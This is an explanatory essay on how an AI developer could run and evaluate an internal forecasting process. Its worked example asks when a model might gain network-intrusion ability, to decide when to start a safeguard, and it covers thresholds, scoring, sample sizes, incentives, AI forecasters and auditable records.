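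The test is also difficult because most forecasts don't change what anyone does. Suppose a forecast that changes a manager's choice saves the company $1 million on average, and the standard deviation of results across decisions is $2 million. If every forecast changed a choice, the test would need about 63 decisions with forecasts and 63 without. If only one in five did, the average saving would fall to $200,000, and the test would need 25 times as many, or about 1,570 in each group.

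A better design would need far fewer decisions. Before each decision, the manager writes down what she would do without a forecast and what probability would change her mind. Forecasters then make a forecast for every decision, and a coin toss determines whether she sees it. The analysts compare results only for the decisions that, according to her notes, the forecast should have changed. If one decision in five is of this kind, the company would need about 630 decisions in total instead of 3,140.

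The notes would also help the company tell whether managers use the forecasts and whether using them improves results. If managers who see a forecast don't do what they had said they would, they aren't using the forecasts. If they do but the results are no better, the problem is probably the forecasts or the managers' thresholds. The company could add a group of managers who neither write notes nor see a forecast, to test the theory that the real benefit comes from discussing the question.

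Few companies make 630 comparable decisions, but a large funder might assess that many grant applications over a few years, and a developer might make that many small choices about filters or spare computing capacity. An economics researcher who replied to the critic said she was planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions in her field. She already uses forecasts of an experiment's results to work out how many participants it needs.

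A developer should not withhold a forecast of serious danger from its managers to test whether forecasts improve decisions. Catastrophes are also too rare for such a trial to produce enough results. The developer could test forecasts on routine decisions, but it would then have to judge how far the findings apply to releasing a dangerous model.

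## What would a measurement-based forecasting process look like inside an organisation?

Suppose a developer has to decide in January 2027 whether to start building a safeguard that quarter. The safeguard would restrict the strongest hacking abilities of the developer's models to vetted customers, and would take nine months to build. The developer has promised to hold back any model that can break into well-defended computer networks until the safeguard is ready.

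### From a decision to a question

Good Judgment takes its question topics from decision-makers and warns that forecasting can otherwise become a parlour game. The developer therefore begins a written record with the decision, before anyone mentions a probability. The manager can start the project in January or wait until April, and she writes that she would wait if she had no forecast.

She also writes down the probability that would change her mind. Starting in January would cost $2 million more than starting in April, because the developer would have to hire contractors. If one of its models crosses the line before 2028, the later start would delay that model's release by up to three months, at an average cost of $20 million. The action threshold is therefore $2 million divided by $20 million, or 10%. She has to commit to it before she sees the forecast, because otherwise she could pick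 a threshold that justified what she already wanted to do.

A colleague with no stake in the project then writes the question:

> Before 1 January 2028, will a model that the developer has trained break into at least eight of ten practice networks without human help?

The resolution criteria name an outside testing firm, which keeps the networks offline and tests each new model within two weeks of when its training ends. The model gets 48 hours and a fixed compute budget for each network. The firm's report settles the question, which is void if the firm stops testing.

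Technical terms that sound exact may still need a definition. Sempere points out that a count of a computer's operations depends on their numerical precision, and a multiplication followed by an addition can count as one operation or two. His forecasting group defined a "leading lab" as one that had, in the past two years, trained a model with at least 1% of the compute used in the largest training run up to then. This rule can include a newcomer that a fixed list of companies would miss, but somebody has to keep the data on training runs up to date.

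The main question may not settle until the end of 2027, which is too late to help the manager in April, so the record also needs questions that settle within a few months. Two candidates are whether, by 31 March, the developer's best model will break into four of the ten networks and whether it will pass a general programming exam. The forecasters first answer the main question, which they put at 18%, and then estimate how each result would change that figure.

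| Possible result by 31 March | Chance of a yes | Main forecast after a yes | Main forecast after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks into four networks | 30% | 46% | 6% |
| Passes the programming exam | 50% | 19% | 17% |

The network test is worth including because a failure would lower the main forecast below the 10% threshold. The developer drops the exam because its result couldn't change the decision.

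For AI taking over AI research, Abaluck suggests a different kind of early indicator, which is how much a new model can speed up the training of other models. He cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview made a small neural network train about 52 times faster, compared with four times for a skilled human.

### Collecting the forecasts and making the choice

Five forecasters answer the main question privately, and each writes a paragraph of reasons. A product manager answers 6%, an engineer who trains models 14%, a security engineer 35%, a paid outside forecaster 20% and an AI forecaster 10%. The median is 14%.

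The forecasters discuss the question only after each has answered in private. The security engineer says she watched the newest model get most of the way into one network before it ran out of time. If the product manager had spoken first, the engineer might have kept quiet or lowered her estimate. The forecasters then answer again in private, and the median rises to 18%. The developer decided beforehand to use the median of these later answers. It doesn't extremise them, because the forecasters now share most of their evidence.

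An analyst also extends the trend in past test scores, without using judgment about the new model. This gives 8% for the main question and 20% for the early indicator.

The forecast is above the threshold, but the manager decides to wait until April. The project would need three engineers who are finishing another safeguard, and she estimates that moving them would cost a further $2.5 million. Managers should be free to override a forecast as long as they record the reason at the time.

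| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Decision, 11 January 2027 | Start the safeguard now or in April |
| Choice without a forecast | April |
| Action threshold | 10% |
| Main question | Eight of ten networks before 1 January 2028 |
| Forecasts before discussion | 6%, 10%, 14%, 20%, 35% (median 14%) |
| Forecasts after discussion | 10%, 12%, 18%, 20%, 30% (median 18%) |
| Trend | 8% |
| Early indicator, four networks by 31 March | Forecast 30%, trend 20% |
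| Choice | April |
| Override | Yes: moving three engineers would cost another $2.5 million |
| Early result | Yes, five networks |
| Main result | Open |

### Reviewing the decision

By 31 March the newest model has broken into five networks. The developer starts the project in April and may well have to hold back a model at the end of the year. The choice to wait looks bad now, but the manager couldn't have known the test result in January.

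A reviewer therefore gets the record with the results removed. If moving the engineers would have cost $2.5 million, starting in January would have cost $4.5 million, and the threshold should have been 22.5%. The forecast of 18% was below that, so waiting was reasonable, and the mistake was leaving the engineers out of the original cost. The reviewer should check the $2.5 million with somebody other than the manager. If the manager made it up to defend a choice she preferred, the decision was poor even if no model crosses the line.

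One override doesn't show much. If managers override ten forecasts in a year, nearly always to delay a project, the thresholds probably leave out a real downside, or the managers are ignoring the forecasts.

The developer can already score the early indicator. The forecasters' 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49, and the trend's 20% gets 0.64. Both scores are poor, but the forecasters' is better by 0.15.

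### What to measure

The developer should score each forecast as it stood on the day of the decision. Otherwise, a forecaster could improve her record by moving to 99% the day before a question settles, when the forecast is no longer useful to the manager.

Calibration is the easiest measure to explain, but an internal forecasting record mixes questions about models, staff and customers, some of which resolve in weeks and others in years. Merkle and Hartman, in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, caution that the usual ways of splitting a Brier score into calibration and discrimination don't easily apply to such a mixture. A developer might be well calibrated overall because its overconfidence about its own schedules offsets its excessive caution about its models.

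The developer can measure skill by subtracting the forecasters' Brier score from the trend's. Dividing one score by the other to get a percentage improvement can be improper, as MacKay (2025) warns in *Who has the best probabilities?*. Suppose the trend gives 20%, a forecaster believes 30%, and the developer grades her on her score divided by the trend's for each question. Her expected grade is best if she reports about 3% instead of 30%, because the division magnifies her errors most when the trend turns out to be nearly right. Subtraction avoids this problem because it only shifts her score by an amount she can't affect.

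A warning's lead time runs from when the forecast crosses the threshold to when the event happens. If a model crossed the line on 1 November 2027, the January forecast would have given nearly ten months' warning, enough for a nine-month project. The trend's 8% would have given no warning in January. Events that nobody warned about should count as a lead time of zero, because otherwise the developer's average could improve when its forecasters missed more events.

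The developer should compare costs rather than just count false alarms, because a threshold as low as 10% will produce many false alarms even if the forecasts are well calibrated. At the original estimates, every early start costs $2 million, whether or not the danger is real, and each missed danger costs $20 million. An early start that prevents a miss therefore saves a net $18 million, which pays for nine false alarms.

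Finally, the developer can count how often a forecast changed a decision by comparing each choice with the one the manager wrote down beforehand. The January forecast didn't change the manager's decision. If no forecast does all year, the developer should look for decisions where managers are less sure what to do.

### How many questions it takes

In October 2025, the gap between the best language model and the superforecasters on ForecastBench was 0.02 in Brier score. To detect a gap of this size between two of its own forecasters, a developer would subtract one's score from the other's on each question and average the differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the average over n questions is 0.15/√n. For an 80% chance of finding the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance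 level plus 0.84 for the 80%). Therefore

> n = (2.8 × 0.15 / gap)²

For a gap of 0.02, this is 21², or about 440 questions. A developer that asks twenty a year would need 22 years.

| True gap in Brier score | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 1,770 |
| 0.02 | about 440 |
| 0.05 | about 70 |
| 0.10 | about 20 |

MacKay gives a quick way to check whether the gap between two forecasters' scores could be luck. If their forecasts typically differ by 15 percentage points, luck contributes a standard deviation of at most 0.15/√n to the gap over n questions. For twenty questions that is 0.034, so a gap of 0.02 could easily be luck. MacKay concludes that he probably got lucky when he won his mathematics department's forecasting contest for the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002.

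*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* reached a similar result by simulation. It compared a forecaster who always knew the true probability with one whose forecasts were off by 6.5 percentage points on average. Over 50 questions, the worse forecaster won about 24% of the time.

The questions also have to be independent. If the differences between two forecasters' scores had a correlation of 0.01 across questions, 440 questions would count as about 82 independent ones, and no number of questions would count as more than 100. Comparing forecasters on the same questions helps, because a surprise that worsens both their scores largely cancels out.

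Another problem is that frequent checking makes false positives more likely. A developer that runs the usual significance test after each of four quarters, and stops as soon as it finds a significant gap, has about a 13% chance of finding one between two equally good forecasters. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* describes confidence intervals that stay valid however often people check the results.

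### What a firm with twenty questions can learn

Twenty questions are enough to identify a forecaster who is hardly better than a coin toss, because always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is 0.1 worse than a respectable 0.15. They can also reveal serious overconfidence. A forecast of q implies an expected score of q(1 − q), so a forecaster who gives each of twenty events an 80% chance expects an average of 0.16. If eight of the events don't happen, her actual average is 0.28. A well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about 3% of the time.

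Metaculus points out that this comparison of expected and actual scores isn't itself a proper score. Someone who says 50% every time expects a score of 0.25 and gets exactly that, however little she knows. The developer can use the comparison to find a problem but shouldn't pay people for doing well on it.

The organisation can also review its forecasters' written reasons, such as whether they looked for a base rate and whether they noticed evidence against their view. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) combined 60 scores into a single measure of the quality of written reasons and checked it against accuracy in forecasting tournaments. A small firm with only twenty questions has far too little data to work out which of the 60 scores matter, so it would have to take its checklist from research like this.

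Many faults in the process will show up without statistical analysis. After a year, the developer will know how many questions nobody could settle, how often forecasts arrived after the decision, and whether managers gave reasons for overrides.

It could also get more data by asking its forecasters about other subjects. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents to write 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts, and other agents to select 1,499 of them. They estimate from a check of 100 that about 4% of the questions should be void, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Their AI system for settling the questions was wrong about 5% of the time. It was especially likely to miss questions that should be void, and missed two of the three in the sample. Settling a question by hand took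 an average of 13 minutes, so 440 would take about 95 hours.

A good record on hundreds of questions about court cases and hurricanes would help the developer choose its forecasters, but it wouldn't show whether they can predict when a model will be able to break into networks.

### Managers, shares and bonuses

A manager who wants to wait may keep asking for forecasts until she gets a figure below 10%. The developer can prevent this by setting the date of the forecast in advance and recording every answer.

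Other managers want a single number because it looks more certain than a range. In the example, the final answers run from 10% to 30%. None is below the original threshold of 10%, so the disagreement wouldn't change the decision at that threshold. But at the corrected threshold of 22.5%, only the security engineer's 30% is high enough to justify an early start, and the manager should find out what the engineer knows before deciding to wait.

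Staff may have much more money at stake in the company than in the forecast. Anthropic's seven founders sold nearly $2 billion of shares in its public offering, according to a TechCrunch report listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of shares and thinks the price would fall by 1% if a worrying forecast became public. She stands to lose $20,000, so a $500 forecasting prize won't do much to encourage her to forecast honestly. A product manager whose promotion depends on the next release has a similar conflict of interest.

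The median gives some protection against a single extreme forecast. If the product manager had said 0% instead of 10%, or the security engineer 90% instead of 30%, it would still have been 18%. But three of the five forecasters are employees, and if all three own shares and lower their answers, the median will fall. The developer would do better to replace one of them with another outsider. It should also record who has a stake and compare their forecasts over time with those of people who don't. Abaluck suggests internal prediction markets in which employees have to trade with company money, though this wouldn't remove the larger incentive from their shares.

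Bonuses can make forecasts worse. Suppose the developer pays a bonus for an average Brier score below 0.20 over twenty questions, and a forecaster has a total of 3.9 after nineteen, so she needs less than 0.1 on the last. She believes the event has a 60% chance, but an honest forecast of 60% would score at least 0.16 and lose her the bonus. If she says 70%, she has a 60% chance of getting it. MacKay therefore recommends making a bonus proportional to the score. He also advises against giving the whole prize to the winner, because people close behind the leader will gamble on extreme forecasts near the end.

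Any of the other measures can become a target. Forecasters whose bosses complain about false alarms will lower their probabilities. Staff judged on calibration can do well without being useful. In an example from *Calibeating* (2022), it rains every other day, and someone who forecasts 50% every day is as well calibrated as someone who gets each day right. People who choose their own questions can choose easy ones. The developer can limit this by having someone else choose the questions and by paying for improvement over a forecast based on the trend, which also scores well on easy questions.

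Scoring people individually also gives them a reason to withhold information. In the example, the security engineer would have had a better chance of beating her colleagues if she hadn't told them about the test. Sempere suggests putting forecasters in teams, so that they gain by sharing information.

### Broken tests, leaks and misleading indicators

Suppose the testing firm discovers in June that a configuration error makes three of the ten networks impossible to enter. No model could then reach eight, and the question would resolve as no regardless of how dangerous the models became. To avoid this, the firm can keep spare networks and have professional hackers confirm beforehand that each network can be entered. The resolution criteria should specify when the firm may use the spares. If the forecasters could decide this afterwards, they would be tempted to choose whatever improved their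 score.

A test can also become too easy if a description of its networks gets into a model's training data, because the model may then pass from memory. The testing firm can check for this by running the same model on networks the firm has never used before. A large drop in the score would suggest a leak.

Leaks of the forecasts themselves are harder to repair. A 46% forecast of a dangerous capability could alarm customers. If the company is listed, it could also move the share price, and employees who have seen the forecast may not be allowed to trade. The developer can limit the full record to a few people and give other managers only the probability they need. It should also store forecasters' reasons separately from the numbers, because forecasters who expect their notes to leak to the press will write less candidly.

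An early indicator may have little to do with the main question. For instance, a model might break into four easy networks by trying common passwords and make no further progress. With only one main question, the developer can't check the connection statistically, but it can use several indicators that would fail for different reasons. A second indicator might be how far the model gets into the hardest network.

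The organisation should also check whether forecasters update their forecasts as they said they would. They expected to raise their forecast to 46% if the model broke into four networks. If they raise it only to 20% after the model breaks into five, either they have learned something else or their earlier answer was careless. Forecasters on the biological-risk panels may have had the same problem.

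### AI forecasters as extra staff

An AI forecaster can answer every question in the record, repeat the work each week, and read thousands of pages of test reports that no outside expert has time for. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, so a developer may not need to buy a specialised system.

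In the latest comparison with people, reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points a question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. But a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so a few good AI forecasters are likely to be more useful than a crowd of mediocre ones.

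Extra copies of the same model can also dominate a panel's forecast. If a developer adds five copies that all forecast 10% to a panel of four people, the median will be 10% whatever the people forecast. The copies should together count as one forecaster.

An internal AI forecaster's main advantage is access to confidential documents, but this access creates two difficulties. First, sending the documents to an outside company's model could leak them, so the developer may prefer to run an openly available model on its own secure machines. This also avoids using a model to assess its own dangers. Second, the documents may be too optimistic. If a project plan allots nine months to a safeguard, the forecaster may use that estimate without adjusting it. The developer can run one copy of the forecaster with the documents and another with only public information, and have a person investigate any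 large difference between their forecasts.

The developer can test an AI forecaster on past decisions before relying on it. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how start-ups give their systems snapshots of past data, change the instructions, and see how the forecasts would have changed. Human forecasters can't repeat a forecast this way because they can't forget what happened. The developer could run the same test using its own files as they stood in January 2025. Its confidential results are less likely than public news to be in an outside model's training data.

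Such tests can still reveal the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the way past questions are selected can show how they turned out. For example, if a question about whether something will happen before 2030 has already been resolved, the answer is almost certainly yes. The best test uses questions that are still open. A developer makes a related error if it tries 20 models on the same questions and reports the winner's score, because the winner will probably do worse on its next forecasts. Abaluck avoids this error by using only earlier rounds to pick the best model for each round.

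The organisation will also have to repeat the tests, because the results can go out of date. De Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but a year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), thought they were close.

AI forecasters can help with other parts of the process, including finding ambiguities in a question before anyone answers it. Bosse and colleagues found that the Brier score of AI forecasts improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when the system first broke each question into smaller ones. Good Judgment uses AI to write questions and reports, but always keeps people involved in its work for clients.

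### Letting outsiders check the record

A developer that controls its own record can change a forecast after the event or delete embarrassing ones. An outside auditor can prevent this without reading anything secret. On the day of each decision, the developer runs the record through a program that turns any file into a short code, called a hash, and sends the hash to the auditor. Changing even one digit in the record would produce a different hash. The record should include a long string of random characters so that no one can work out its contents by trying every probability from 0% to 100%.

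The developer must also number its records consecutively. Otherwise it could register several versions of a forecast and later show only the best one, which would make the record misleading even though all the codes were genuine.

An auditor who is allowed to read the files can check that the manager set each threshold before seeing the forecast. She can also settle a random sample of questions herself. Twenty questions, at 13 minutes each, would take her a little over four hours. If 5% of the developer's answers were wrong, she would have a 64% chance of finding at least one error.

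She should also look for decisions that are missing from the record. If the developer released three models during the year but the record contains forecasts for only two, she should ask who decided to leave out the third.
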